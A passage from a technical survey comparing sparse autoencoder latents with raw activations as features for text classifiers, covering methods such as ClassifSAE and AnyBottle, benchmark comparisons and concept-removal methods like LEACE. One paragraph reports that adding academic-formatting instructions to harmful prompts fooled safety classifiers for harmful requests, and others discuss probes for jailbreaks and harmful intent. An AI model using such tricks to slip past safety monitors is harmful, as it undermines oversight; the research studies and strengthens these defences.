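where $\pi_j$ is the 99th percentile of the latent's activations on the training texts and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Differences above the 99th percentile disappear. If the percentile counts texts on which the latent is inactive, a latent active on fewer than 1% of texts has $\pi_j = 0$, and the formula turns it into little more than an on-off signal.

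The remaining steps are to select a small number of latents, fit a linear head and name the selected latents. An L1 penalty can select the latents, as it did for the sentiment neuron. When two latents nearly always occur together, the penalty may keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily, which hardly changes the accuracy but changes the explanation. The linear head can also lose content, as the negation example showed. Naming comes last, as in the image classifier Discover-then-Name (2024).

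### Training the dictionary and the classifier together

Selecting latents from a trained SAE works only if the SAE happened to learn useful ones. ClassifSAE, by Le Bail and colleagues, instead trains the SAE and a linear classifier together. It is meant to explain a language model that already performs the classification, so the classifier learns to reproduce the model's predicted labels rather than the true ones.

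The classifier has access to only a small reserved block of latents, set to 20 in the main experiments. The other latents help to reconstruct the activations. Because the classifier's errors also adjust the SAE, training moves content that matters for the task into the reserved block. The full loss is

$$0.01\,L_{\text{SAE}} + L_{\text{class}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{rate}},$$

where $L_{\text{SAE}}$ measures reconstruction error, $L_{\text{class}}$ measures the classifier's errors and $L_{\text{rate}}$ penalises latents that are active on too many texts:

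$$L_{\text{rate}} = \sum_j \sum_{i \notin I_j} |z_{ij}|.$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the activation of latent $j$ on text $i$, and $I_j$ is the set of texts in the current training batch on which that latent is strongest. Le Bail and colleagues used batches of 500 texts and a target rate of 10%, so $I_j$ contains 50 texts. A latent active on 40 texts adds nothing to the loss. If it is active on 80, the loss sums its activations on the 30 of those texts where it is weakest.

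On average across the datasets, the reserved latents were active on 8% to 10% of texts, depending on the language model, compared with 18% to 45% for the latents of an ordinary SAE. The penalty also discourages representing a broad concept with one latent. In a balanced set of film reviews, a latent for positive sentiment would be active on half the texts, well over the limit, so training favours several narrower latents.

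Le Bail and colleagues ran experiments on four datasets: AG News (news articles in four topics), IMDB film reviews, and two sets of tweets, one labelled for offensive language and the other for sentiment. The classifiers they explained were seven language models with 110 million to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they replaced the activations at one layer with a reconstruction from the selected concepts, ran the rest of the model, and measured how often the predicted label stayed the same, which they call recovery accuracy.

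ClassifSAE's recovery accuracy, averaged over the datasets, ranged from 95.9% to 98.4% across language models. An ordinary SAE, with 20 latents chosen afterwards by logistic regression, ranged from 88.9% to 98.5%. ClassifSAE did better on five of the seven models, with the largest advantage on the biggest, Llama 3.1 8B (96.4% against 88.9%). HI-Concept, an earlier method that trains concepts to have a large effect on the model's predictions, scored higher than ClassifSAE on all seven but was much slower, taking 84 minutes to train on AG News with Llama, compared with 14 for ClassifSAE.

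Recovery accuracy measures how often the language model's prediction stays the same after reconstruction, not how often it is correct. On the sentiment tweets, Llama was right only 65.2% of the time and ClassifSAE's concepts preserved about 93% of its predictions, so the accuracy after reconstruction could be anywhere from about 58% to 72%. The predictions also come from the language model's remaining layers, not from the linear classifier, so these results do not directly show how well a linear classifier on 20 latents would perform.

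The concepts can still help explain a particular mistake. Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on AG News, classified a report of Lithuania's Olympic basketball win over the United States as "World" instead of "Sports". Two latents associated with sports were active, but so was one associated with world news, and it responded strongly to the news agency's tag, "(AFP) AFP".

### Deciding how many concepts are enough, and learning them from the task

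ClassifSAE fixes the number of concepts in advance, whereas CT-CBM, the method of Bhan and colleagues, uses a stopping rule. As Stammer and colleagues describe it, CT-CBM ranks candidate concepts by the importance of their activations and adds them until a residual branch plateaus. This branch is a path to the label that bypasses the concepts and can supply information they lack. At the plateau, new concepts no longer reduce the need for the branch, so there is little reason to add more. The concept set may still be incomplete, however, and the classifier may still rely heavily on the branch if none of the candidates capture the missing information.

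*Gated Concept Adapters* attaches small modules to several layers of a language model to convert each token's activations into concept scores, without candidates or a dictionary. A learned gate between 0 and 1 scales each score. The model then takes a weighted average over the tokens at each layer and combines the layers, using different layer weights for each label. Training uses class labels but no concept labels, so the task shapes the features from the start, and penalties discourage overlapping or diffuse concepts.

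The contribution of concept $j$ at layer $\ell$ to label $k$ is

$$a_{k\ell}\,c_{\ell j}\,w_{kj},$$

where $c_{\ell j}$ is the pooled concept score, $w_{kj}$ is the classifier's weight and $a_{k\ell}$ is the weight of the layer. This looks like the contribution formula for a linear head with one extra factor. But the layer weights themselves depend on the concept scores, so if a user overwrites a score, they change too. The prediction is a simple weighted sum only while the layer weights are held fixed.

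The most informative test used GoEmotions, a dataset in which each text can have any of 28 emotion labels. The measure was macro-F1, which scores each emotion on both missed labels and false alarms, then averages the scores so that rare emotions count as much as common ones. All the models compared use the language model RoBERTa.

| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa fine-tuned without concepts | 0.523 |
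| Concepts added to RoBERTa after fine-tuning | 0.509 |
| Concepts and RoBERTa trained together | 0.459 |
| The same, using only the final layer | 0.459 |
| The same as the joint model, without concept penalties | 0.451 |
| Concepts added to RoBERTa without any fine-tuning | 0.380 |

The penalties and the use of several layers made no clear difference to accuracy, since scores varied by about 0.01 between training runs. Fine-tuning the underlying language model on the task first mattered far more. Concept modules on a frozen RoBERTa scored 0.509 if it had been fine-tuned this way and 0.380 if it had not. Fine-tuning apparently puts emotion content into the activations, or at least into a form that the small modules can extract. The joint model lost most of its accuracy on rare emotions.

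Using concepts reduces performance only slightly, if at all, when the classes are fewer and clearer. On AG News, the jointly trained model reached 94.4% accuracy and the version built on a fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 95.1%, compared with 94.8% for RoBERTa without concepts. Two existing concept-based methods, the CB-LLM classifier of Sun and colleagues and HI-Concept, reached 94.5% and 94.7%. Differences this small are weak evidence about which way of finding concepts is best. In toxicity detection, the concept model's F1 score on the main label was 0.708, compared with 0.716 for the same language model without concepts.

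In a harder test, the language model Qwen had to fill in a missing verb or auxiliary from its full vocabulary. The correct word was among its top ten guesses 80.9% of the time with concepts and 86.8% without. The drop came from ordinary verbs. On auxiliaries such as "is" or "have", the first guess was right slightly more often with concepts than without, which suggests that the concepts preserved grammatical information better than specific word meanings.

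### Selecting latents with a teacher

AnyBottle, the method of Stammer and colleagues, selects latents one at a time from a full SAE dictionary. It guides the selection with a teacher, a more flexible classifier that need not be interpretable. In the main text experiments, the teacher is a two-layer neural network trained on the class labels, with the last-token activations of the frozen language model Gemma-2-2B as input.

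Write $Y_T$ for the teacher's outputs, with one row per text and one column per class, and $S$ for the latents selected so far. Let $\hat C_S$ hold the pooled activations of those latents, plus a column of ones. AnyBottle finds the weights $\hat W$ that best predict the teacher's outputs by least squares and computes what is left over:

$$R = Y_T - \hat C_S \hat W.$$

This residual $R$ is large for texts on which the selected latents cannot yet explain the teacher's output. AnyBottle takes the texts with the largest residuals, 800 for AG News and 500 for the other dataset. In each of these, it looks for tokens that matter to the teacher's output but not to the current head's. Latents active on such tokens become candidates, and those that are strong and recur across several texts make up a shortlist of up to 30. Each candidate $j$ then gets the score

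$$s_j = \frac{\|c_j^\top R\|}{\|c_j\| + \epsilon},$$

where $c_j$ lists the latent's pooled activations on all texts. The numerator measures how closely those activations line up with the residual, and the denominator removes the advantage of latents that are simply strong. The candidate with the highest score joins the set, a new head is trained, and the search repeats.

Suppose there are four texts and one output, with residuals of 2, 1, −1 and −2.

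| Latent | Activations | $c_j^\top R$ | $\lVert c_j\rVert$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 3 | 2.00 |
| B | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1.41 | 2.12 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Latent B has the highest score, even though A is three times as strong, because B helps with two texts. Latent C scores zero because it is equally strong on every text, and the column of ones already accounts for anything constant. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the square of the score is how much the squared error falls if the latent gets its best weight and nothing else changes. The squared error here starts at 10, and B would reduce it to 5.5 and A to 6.

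So if every latent in the dictionary had a score of zero, no weighted sum of latents could reduce the error further. The scoring formula alone would therefore miss nothing that a linear head could use to match the teacher. The full procedure can still miss something useful for this because it scores only the shortlist, rejects latents whose directions are too similar to ones already chosen, and has several rules for stopping early. It also searches for content that predicts the teacher's outputs, which may differ from content that predicts the correct labels.

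Once the set is complete, AnyBottle trains the final head on the true labels with nested dropout. Each training step keeps the first few concepts discovered and sets the rest to zero. The number kept varies randomly between steps, so the head learns to predict from both short and long lists. For a new text, the classifier can add concepts one by one and stop once its confidence is high enough.

In the image experiments, two concepts were enough to identify one photograph of a gorilla with more than 90% confidence. Text classification needed more concepts. On AG News, the head needed 63 of its roughly 94 concepts to reach 90% of its full accuracy, and 64 to reach 95%. These numbers may be so close because training always kept either a power of two or the full set of concepts, and a head trained with 32 and 64 concepts won't necessarily work well with 50.

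### What the dictionary lacks and what selection misses

Stammer and colleagues tested AnyBottle on AG News and on PubMed-20k, where the task is to decide whether a sentence from a medical abstract states the background, objective, methods, results or conclusion. They compared it with a linear probe on the whole dictionary. They also repeated both tests with a much weaker teacher, the language model Gemma-3-1B, which they prompted for the class but did not train on the task. The repeated tests used a different dictionary, with 16,384 latents, taken from the same model.

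The figures below are balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies within each class), with the number of concepts in brackets. For the probe, that number includes only latents active on at least five test texts, although the probe was trained on the whole dictionary.

| Dataset and teacher | Teacher | AnyBottle | Probe on the whole dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, trained | 90.54% | 90.36% (94) | 90.42% (31,477) |
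| PubMed, trained | 76.05% | 76.03% (100) | 73.58% (25,893) |
| AG News, prompted | 69.68% | 70.50% (30) | 88.25% (9,710) |
| PubMed, prompted | 27.88% | 43.81% (23) | 70.92% (7,853) |

With a trained teacher, about 100 latents did as well as tens of thousands. The AG News result is about four points below those in *Gated Concept Adapters*. A likely reason is that Gemma stayed frozen, whereas the RoBERTa models had been fine-tuned on the task. Latent selection cannot be the main cause, because the teacher scored no higher.

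With the prompted teacher, AnyBottle selected latents poorly on PubMed. It reached 43.81% accuracy, while the probe reached 70.92% with the same dictionary. The latents therefore contained enough linearly readable content, and the 27-point gap came from selection. The teacher was only slightly better than guessing, which would give 20%. A latent that separates methods from results scores low if the teacher's outputs do not reflect that distinction. One of the stopping rules also ends the search when the head's accuracy comes close to the teacher's, which happens easily when the teacher is poor. AnyBottle still outperformed the teacher by 16 points because its final head learned from the true labels.

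Stammer and colleagues caution that AnyBottle selects concepts for agreement with the teacher rather than for correctness, so the selected concepts will reproduce any misleading shortcut the teacher relies on. They argue that a short list of concepts makes such shortcuts easier for a person to spot.

The probe on the whole dictionary is also an imperfect measure of content, because it can score low even when the dictionary contains the content. With the trained teacher on PubMed, it scored 2.5 points lower than AnyBottle, even though the dictionary included the 100 selected latents. The probe could have done about as well as AnyBottle by giving every other latent a weight of zero. It probably scored lower because so many weights are hard to fit to a limited number of texts. A high score from such a probe still shows that the dictionary contains the content.

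High accuracy is weak evidence that a selection method has found the right concepts. When Stammer and colleagues replaced the scoring formula with random selection in the image experiments, accuracy came within 1.4 points of the teacher's or exceeded it on five of the six datasets. Random selection needed more concepts, though, for example 185 instead of 34 on the simplest dataset. Apparently, enough loosely related latents can replace a few good ones. Stammer and colleagues report no such test on text.

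No selection method can find a concept that is missing from the SAE dictionary. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that AnyBottle has this limit, even when the teacher relies on the missing concept. Their clearest example is skin-lesion photographs, which differ greatly from the general images used to train the SAE. AnyBottle was 12.4 points less accurate than its teacher with the original dictionary, and 2.2 points less accurate after the SAE was fine-tuned on the task. They add that fine-tuning is harder when data from the specialised field is scarce, which is also where a general dictionary is most likely to fall short.

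## Comparisons with probes on the model's raw activations

About 100 latents chosen by AnyBottle did as well as a probe on its whole dictionary, but neither result shows what information the SAE had already discarded. Comparison with a raw-activation probe does show this, because that probe has access to everything the SAE receives. A classifier on the latents could still outperform the raw-activation probe, because an SAE can put content into a form that a weighted sum can use, as the negation example showed. A classifier that only has to find a few relevant latents may also need fewer training examples than one that has to fit thousands of weights.

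### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison, using 113 datasets. Each dataset contains texts labelled with the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline made the front page, whether a tweet expresses happiness or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The main experiments used the language model Gemma-2-9B and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for it.

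All the probes used the activations of a text's last token at layer 20. To build an SAE probe, the researchers computed each latent's average value on the positive and the negative training texts, kept the $k$ latents with the largest difference between the two averages, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to them. They used 16 latents for probes that are easy to read and 128 for better accuracy. The baselines were five kinds of classifier on raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

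Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's "quiver" of methods raised the test AUC. They selected the method with the highest AUC on validation data, then applied it to the test data.Selecting the best of many SAE probes by test score would have overstated how well SAEs perform, because the highest score would be partly due to luck.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, test performance fell slightly when a practitioner could choose SAE probes as well as baselines. The practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and on average these probes did worse on the test data than the baselines they replaced.

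Latents might be more useful when training data are poor. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes were selected on up to 40 datasets, but adding them did not meaningfully improve average performance at any setting. In a third experiment, the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels. Because validation labels would also be unreliable in this case, they directly compared logistic regression on raw activations with a 128-latent SAE probe. The SAE probe again had no overall advantage.

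In the fourth condition, the test texts for eight datasets differed systematically from the training texts. For example, they were in another language or mentioned cartoon characters instead of historical figures. Logistic regression on raw activations usually performed better than classifiers on latents. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on the original English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to English and not at all to French.

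They also checked whether SAE probes were failing because they used irrelevant latents. On three tasks, they asked the language model o1 to rank the top eight latents by relevance, based on written descriptions. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on the changed texts by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. These gains were small compared with the drop caused by the change in texts, which suggests that the main problem was latents that did not generalize to the changed texts.

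### Misleading cues and wrong labels

Latents might help people find faults in a dataset even if they do not improve accuracy. In a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a single latent that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82. Kantamneni and colleagues then found that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. But they found the same cue with the raw-activation probe when they applied it to 2.8 million tokens of general text and looked at where its output was highest.

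Another latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, it was active on many sentences that were labelled "grammatical" but looked wrong. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. An earlier check by native speakers had found 13% disagreement. Logistic regression on raw activations also picked out mislabelled sentences.

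With the majority votes as the correct answers, the single latent, a 128-latent probe and the raw-activation probe were about equally accurate overall. On the mislabelled sentences alone, the single latent did best and the raw-activation probe worst. The latent must therefore have done worse than the raw-activation probe on the correctly labelled sentences. This may be because a classifier with a single feature cannot learn the annotators' mistakes but also misses some of what they got right.

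### Results that favour the latents

In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team reported a more positive result, which they described as preliminary, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to detect harmful requests about bioweapons, using a small 18-layer model and the much larger Claude 3 Sonnet, with SAEs trained on extra biology text. With max pooling, the latents did about as well as raw activations, or slightly better, on the synthetic test sets. Raw activations did slightly better on a test set named "human".

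The latents did best on a test set of text translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, where they reached an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. The "living room" latent failed in a similar situation, so latents do not always transfer between languages. Some dictionaries may contain latents that respond to a meaning in any language, while others contain only a latent for the English phrase.

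The latents also helped Bricken and colleagues find a way to fool both types of classifier. One latent that pushed the prediction towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, which were more common in the harmless training prompts. Adding such instructions to 300 harmful prompts made both classifiers label nearly all of them harmless. Phrases found by inspecting the raw dimensions with the largest weights, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", had far less effect. However, this baseline involved inspecting dimensions one at a time. Inspecting the output of the whole raw-activation probe, as Kantamneni and colleagues did, might have revealed the same weakness.

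Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a clearer advantage for latents in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They used logistic regression to detect jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training), harmful prompts and toxic messages. They summed each Gemma Scope latent's activations over all the tokens in a text, then set the sum to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise. Classifiers on these binary features reached macro-F1 scores above 0.8 and usually did better than a probe on the last token's raw activations.

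For toxicity, they also tested transfer between English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Russian. Classifiers trained and tested in the same language did best, with an F1 score that could exceed 0.99 for English. Training on English and testing on another language lowered the score moderately. They also report transfer between models in experiments that used a model's features to predict whether a larger model would answer correctly.

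The Japanese internet company Rakuten uses SAE probes in production to detect personal data in messages to its AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the system, which classifies each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. For privacy reasons, the probes were trained only on synthetic examples. The SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on activations from the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using text that included Japanese.

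On real messages, the SAE probe found a larger share of the personal data than any of the raw-activation probes. A fine-tuned DeBERTa, a smaller language model, did as well as the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item, and better when finding half of an item was enough. Goodfire also prompted Llama to find the personal data, which gave an F1 score of 51%, compared with 96% for the SAE probe. This gap shows that reading the model's activations is useful, but it doesn't show that using an SAE to read them is.

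Goodfire, an interpretability company, helped build the system it evaluated. The notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an interview with two of its staff, list detecting personal data among the tasks on which SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations.

### A loss on harmful intent

*Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports that probes on latents did worse than probes on raw activations when new prompts differed from the training data. The team had expected latents to help, reasoning that a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up incidental patterns.

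The task was to decide whether a user was asking for something harmful. The 4,046 training examples included harmful requests hidden in jailbreaks and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The hardest test set contained 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and misleading harmless prompts that did not appear in training.

A raw-activation probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the hardest test set. No single sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent could fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fit the training data and worked well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the hardest test set. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap to the raw-activation probe.

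Smith and colleagues then trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This lowered the AUC by 0.0018 on ordinary test prompts and by 0.048 on the hardest set (0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE). A reconstruction is a weighted sum of latents plus a constant, so any linear probe on it is equivalent to a linear head on the full set of latents. Selecting too few latents therefore cannot explain the loss. Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAE discards relevant information.

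The team's comparison may slightly favour the raw-activation probe. While inspecting the SAE latents, the team noticed that only the harmless prompts in an early version of the dataset contained questions. They removed this and other misleading differences before training, which helped both kinds of probe. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, but still considers SAEs useful for exploring data and unexplained model behaviour.

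### What 1, 20 or 100 latents lose

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows most clearly how much accuracy a classifier loses when it uses only a short list of latents. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on SST-2 (sentiment in film reviews), AG News, Amazon Polarity (sentiment in product reviews) and Emotion. They used up to 2,000 training examples per class and averaged the activations over at most 64 tokens. They chose latents by the mutual information between the class and whether a latent was active.

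The paper is mainly about a possible flaw in SAEs. In many language models, a few dimensions take extremely large values on certain tokens, often the first. As a result, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers can lie along a single direction. The main experiments use TopK SAEs, which do not penalise large values, so many different combinations of latents can reproduce this direction. In three of the models, an SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents to reproduce this direction on tokens with these extreme values.

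Delisle and Tan therefore let this direction bypass the SAE. If $x$ is an activation vector with the average activation subtracted, and $v$ is a vector of length 1 in the dominant direction, the SAE receives only

$$x - (v \cdot x)\,v.$$

They add the removed part back to the SAE's output, so the rest of the language model still receives it.

The table gives average accuracy over the four datasets for five of the eight language models. In each pair, the first number is for a standard SAE and the second for an SAE with the bypass.

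| Language model | 1 latent | 20 latents | 100 latents | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1 / 56.6 | 75.1 / 74.8 | 79.0 / 79.1 | 80.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 56.4 / 58.2 | 78.8 / 79.7 | 82.6 / 83.0 | 83.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2 / 58.8 | 79.4 / 79.3 | 83.3 / 82.9 | 86.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2 / 60.0 | 78.9 / 79.3 | 82.0 / 82.9 | 86.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7 / 60.8 | 79.8 / 80.1 | 83.9 / 83.9 | 86.4 |

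Across all eight models, probes on 100 latents from a standard SAE were 1.0 to 4.2 points less accurate than probes on raw activations, and probes on 20 latents were 4.9 to 7.3 points less accurate. Probes on a single latent were more than 20 points less accurate, partly because one number can hardly separate the several classes of AG News and Emotion.

With 20 latents, the bypass changed each model's average accuracy by less than one point. The dominant direction carries almost no information about these labels. A probe on that direction alone averaged 38% to 40% accuracy, and removing the direction changed the accuracy of probes on the raw activations by less than 0.2 points.

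Better reconstruction improved accuracy only slightly. The standard SAE for Qwen explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The bypass reduced this error by about a third and raised accuracy with 100 latents by 0.9 points, leaving it 3.3 points below the probe on raw activations.

The bypass matters more for people who choose latents by how much the language model's performance drops when they are removed. In the affected models, only 4% to 39.5% of the top 50 latents by this measure had a match in an SAE trained with another random seed, compared with 73% to 99.5% with the bypass. Without the bypass, a classifier built on latents chosen this way could have a different explanation each time the SAE is retrained.

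### Why the results differ

The main comparisons differ in more than their tasks. The last column describes how the latents did against raw activations.

| Run by | Training examples | Latents per probe | Tokens used: latents / raw | Latents did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT and collaborators | Up to 1,024 | 16 or 128 | Last / last | Slightly worse |
| Anthropic | Number not stated | All, with an L1 penalty | Last or maximum / same | Better on translations, slightly worse on "human" |
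| Harvard and collaborators | Four-fifths of each dataset at a time | All | Sum over all / last | Better |
| Google DeepMind | 4,046 | 1 to 50 | Maximum or one fixed token / same | Worse on new kinds of prompt |
| Goodfire and Rakuten | Number not stated | All | Each token separately / same | Better on real messages |
| University of Chicago | Up to 2,000 per class | 1, 20 or 100 | Mean / mean | Worse |

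Pooling is a more likely reason than layer or dictionary for the disagreement between Gallifant et al. and Kantamneni et al., because both groups tested Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Gallifant et al. compared latents from the whole text with raw activations from a single token. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, classifiers on 20 latents from a standard SAE were 8 to 18 points less accurate when the latents came from the last token instead of an average over tokens. That drop is much larger than the difference in accuracy between 100 latents and raw activations.

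Kantamneni and colleagues measured the effect of pooling directly. With last-token activations on both sides, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When the researchers max-pooled the latents but left the baseline on the last token, the share rose to 19.6%. They then gave the baseline a way to use the whole text too. If $x_t$ is the raw activation vector at token $t$, the output of this attention probe is

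$$\sum_t \alpha_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}.$$

The vector $v$ determines what the probe measures in each token, and $q$ determines how much each token counts. If $q$ is zero, all tokens count equally and the probe is a linear probe on mean-pooled activations. The SAE probes' share fell to 8.7% when this baseline was available and validation data was used to choose between pooled and last-token versions for both SAE and raw-activation probes.

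Bricken and colleagues max-pooled both the latents and the raw activations, but max pooling suits latents better. Suppose one text has two tokens with raw activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and another has a single token with (3, 3). Max pooling gives (3, 3) for both texts, so no probe on the pooled activations can distinguish them. A latent that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 4)$ before pooling is 0 on both tokens of the first text and 2 on the second text. Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed that max-pooling raw activations works poorly.

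The type of classifier can also matter. Goodfire's results are weak evidence about linear heads because its best SAE probe, a random forest, and its best simple raw-activation probe, which used boosted trees, were both nonlinear. A decision tree usually splits the data on one feature at a time, which suits latents but makes it hard to use a concept spread over thousands of raw dimensions. Bricken and colleagues also found that trees did better on latents than on raw activations, although logistic regression beat the trees.

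Allowing more latents usually helps, as Delisle and Tan found, but too many weights seemed to hurt AnyBottle's full-dictionary probe on medical abstracts. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because the raw-activation probes did best there, which may slightly favour these baselines.

The SAE's training text also matters. Training the SAE on extra biology text improved Anthropic's latent classifiers on every test set except "human", and DeepMind found that chat data helped. Goodfire's SAE probe beat the raw-activation probe on Japanese and on mixed-language data, but not on English alone.

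Goodfire suggests that its SAE may have generalised better because it was small, with eight latents per dimension of the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues used about 37 per dimension in their tests on changed texts, so those results do not rule this out. Size is a less convincing explanation for the disagreement about wrong labels. Goodfire found that latents helped when labels were wrong, but Kantamneni and colleagues found no benefit with an SAE that had fewer than five latents per dimension.

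The information an SAE loses may also be recoverable. Where classifiers on latents did worse than classifiers on raw activations, Bricken and colleagues closed the gap by adding the predictions of a second classifier trained on the residual, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Surprisingly, the classifier on the residual alone did about as well as the one on latents. The researchers suggest that the L1 penalty shrinks latent values and so leaves a small part of each concept in the residual, where a linear probe could still detect it.

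### Newer designs and a dispute about the test

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant. Their *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* leaves open the possibility that future SAEs will be more useful. One promising change is whitening, which rescales the activations so that no direction dominates. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 study by Saraswatula and Klindt in which whitening made small sets of latents better at classification, even though the SAEs reconstructed the original activations less accurately. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a defence of SAEs, reports good results from using latents to change a model's behaviour, but it does not test classification.

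In a reply to the DeepMind post, interpretability researcher Sam Marks disputes what its experiments reveal about SAEs. He argues that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable parts might not make sparse probes generalise better. He thinks the experiments instead test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede of their own work that even the model's "true" features might give a probe only a small advantage.

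One of the DeepMind authors replied that he would have accepted a small gap, but that a large one suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concepts, either because the SAEs are poor or because harmful intent is not a single concept in the model. The probe on the SAE reconstruction partly supports him, because it lost accuracy even though it was not restricted to a few latents.

Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to this, but with only eight latents per task, and a language model (o1) rather than a person ranked the latents by relevance.

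## Experiments that remove the target concept from the features

The comparisons between latents and raw activations differed in pooling, classifiers and training text, so it is hard to tell what caused a gap in accuracy. A removal experiment keeps these fixed and changes only the features. If a linear classifier depends on the features' information about its target concept, deleting that information should lower its accuracy to chance. Classifiers for other concepts should stay about as accurate as before if the deletion was precise.

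### Removing one direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which uses probes to find what to delete. It begins by training a linear probe for the concept. If the probe has weights $w$, its score for a feature vector $x$ depends only on the part of $x$ that lies along $w$. INLP subtracts that part:

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\,w.$$

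With $w = (3, 4)$ and $x = (2, 1)$, the fraction is 10/25, or 0.4, so INLP subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The probe's score is now zero for this text and every other text. But a new probe trained on the edited features may find the concept along another direction, so INLP trains another probe, projects out its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe beats guessing. For a yes-or-no concept, each round removes one dimension.

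The best-known early test used GloVe, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector. Ravfogel and colleagues took the 7,500 words most associated with men, the 7,500 most associated with women and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier told male from female words with 100% accuracy before removal and 49.3% after 35 rounds of it. The researchers had picked the words by their position along the line from "she" to "he", which partly explains the perfect starting score but not the fall. A small neural network trained on the edited vectors still reached 85.0%, which means much of the gender content remained in a form that a linear classifier could not use.

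Removing a concept may not require many rounds of projection. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, along the difference between the class means, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The single projection also changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less than INLP did.

### One edit that equalises the class means

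LEACE replaces the repeated probes with one formula. It relies on the equal-means theorem from the theory section. Among all edits of the form "multiply by a matrix and add a constant", LEACE is the one that equalises the means with the smallest average squared change to the features:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean feature vector. The matrix $W$ whitens the features, giving them equal variance in every direction. The matrix $P$ keeps only the directions that covary with the concept after whitening, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening.

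Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 1, and two equally common classes have means of (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). Take a text at (2, 0).

1. Whitening divides each feature by its standard deviation. The text moves to (1, 0), and the difference between the class means changes from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1).
2. The projection finds the part of the text that lies along this difference, which is (0.2, 0.4).
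3. Undoing the whitening turns this into (0.4, 0.4). Subtracting it from the original text gives (1.6, −0.4).

The same steps move both class means to (0, 0). Subtracting each text's component along (1, 1) without whitening would also equalise the means, but the average squared change would be 2.5 instead of 1.6. For a yes-or-no concept, LEACE removes at most one direction in the whitened space, as He and colleagues note.

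*LEACE* removed gender from BERT's embeddings and measured how much language models rely on parts of speech. The second experiment applied the LEACE method to every layer in turn, a procedure called concept scrubbing.

Later work supports the claim that the edit can leave other content intact. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to remove a document's source or language from its embedding. The removal never reduced performance in a test of finding translated sentence pairs. LEACE helped most when the unwanted concept lay along one of the directions in which the embeddings varied most.

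### What nonlinear methods can still recover

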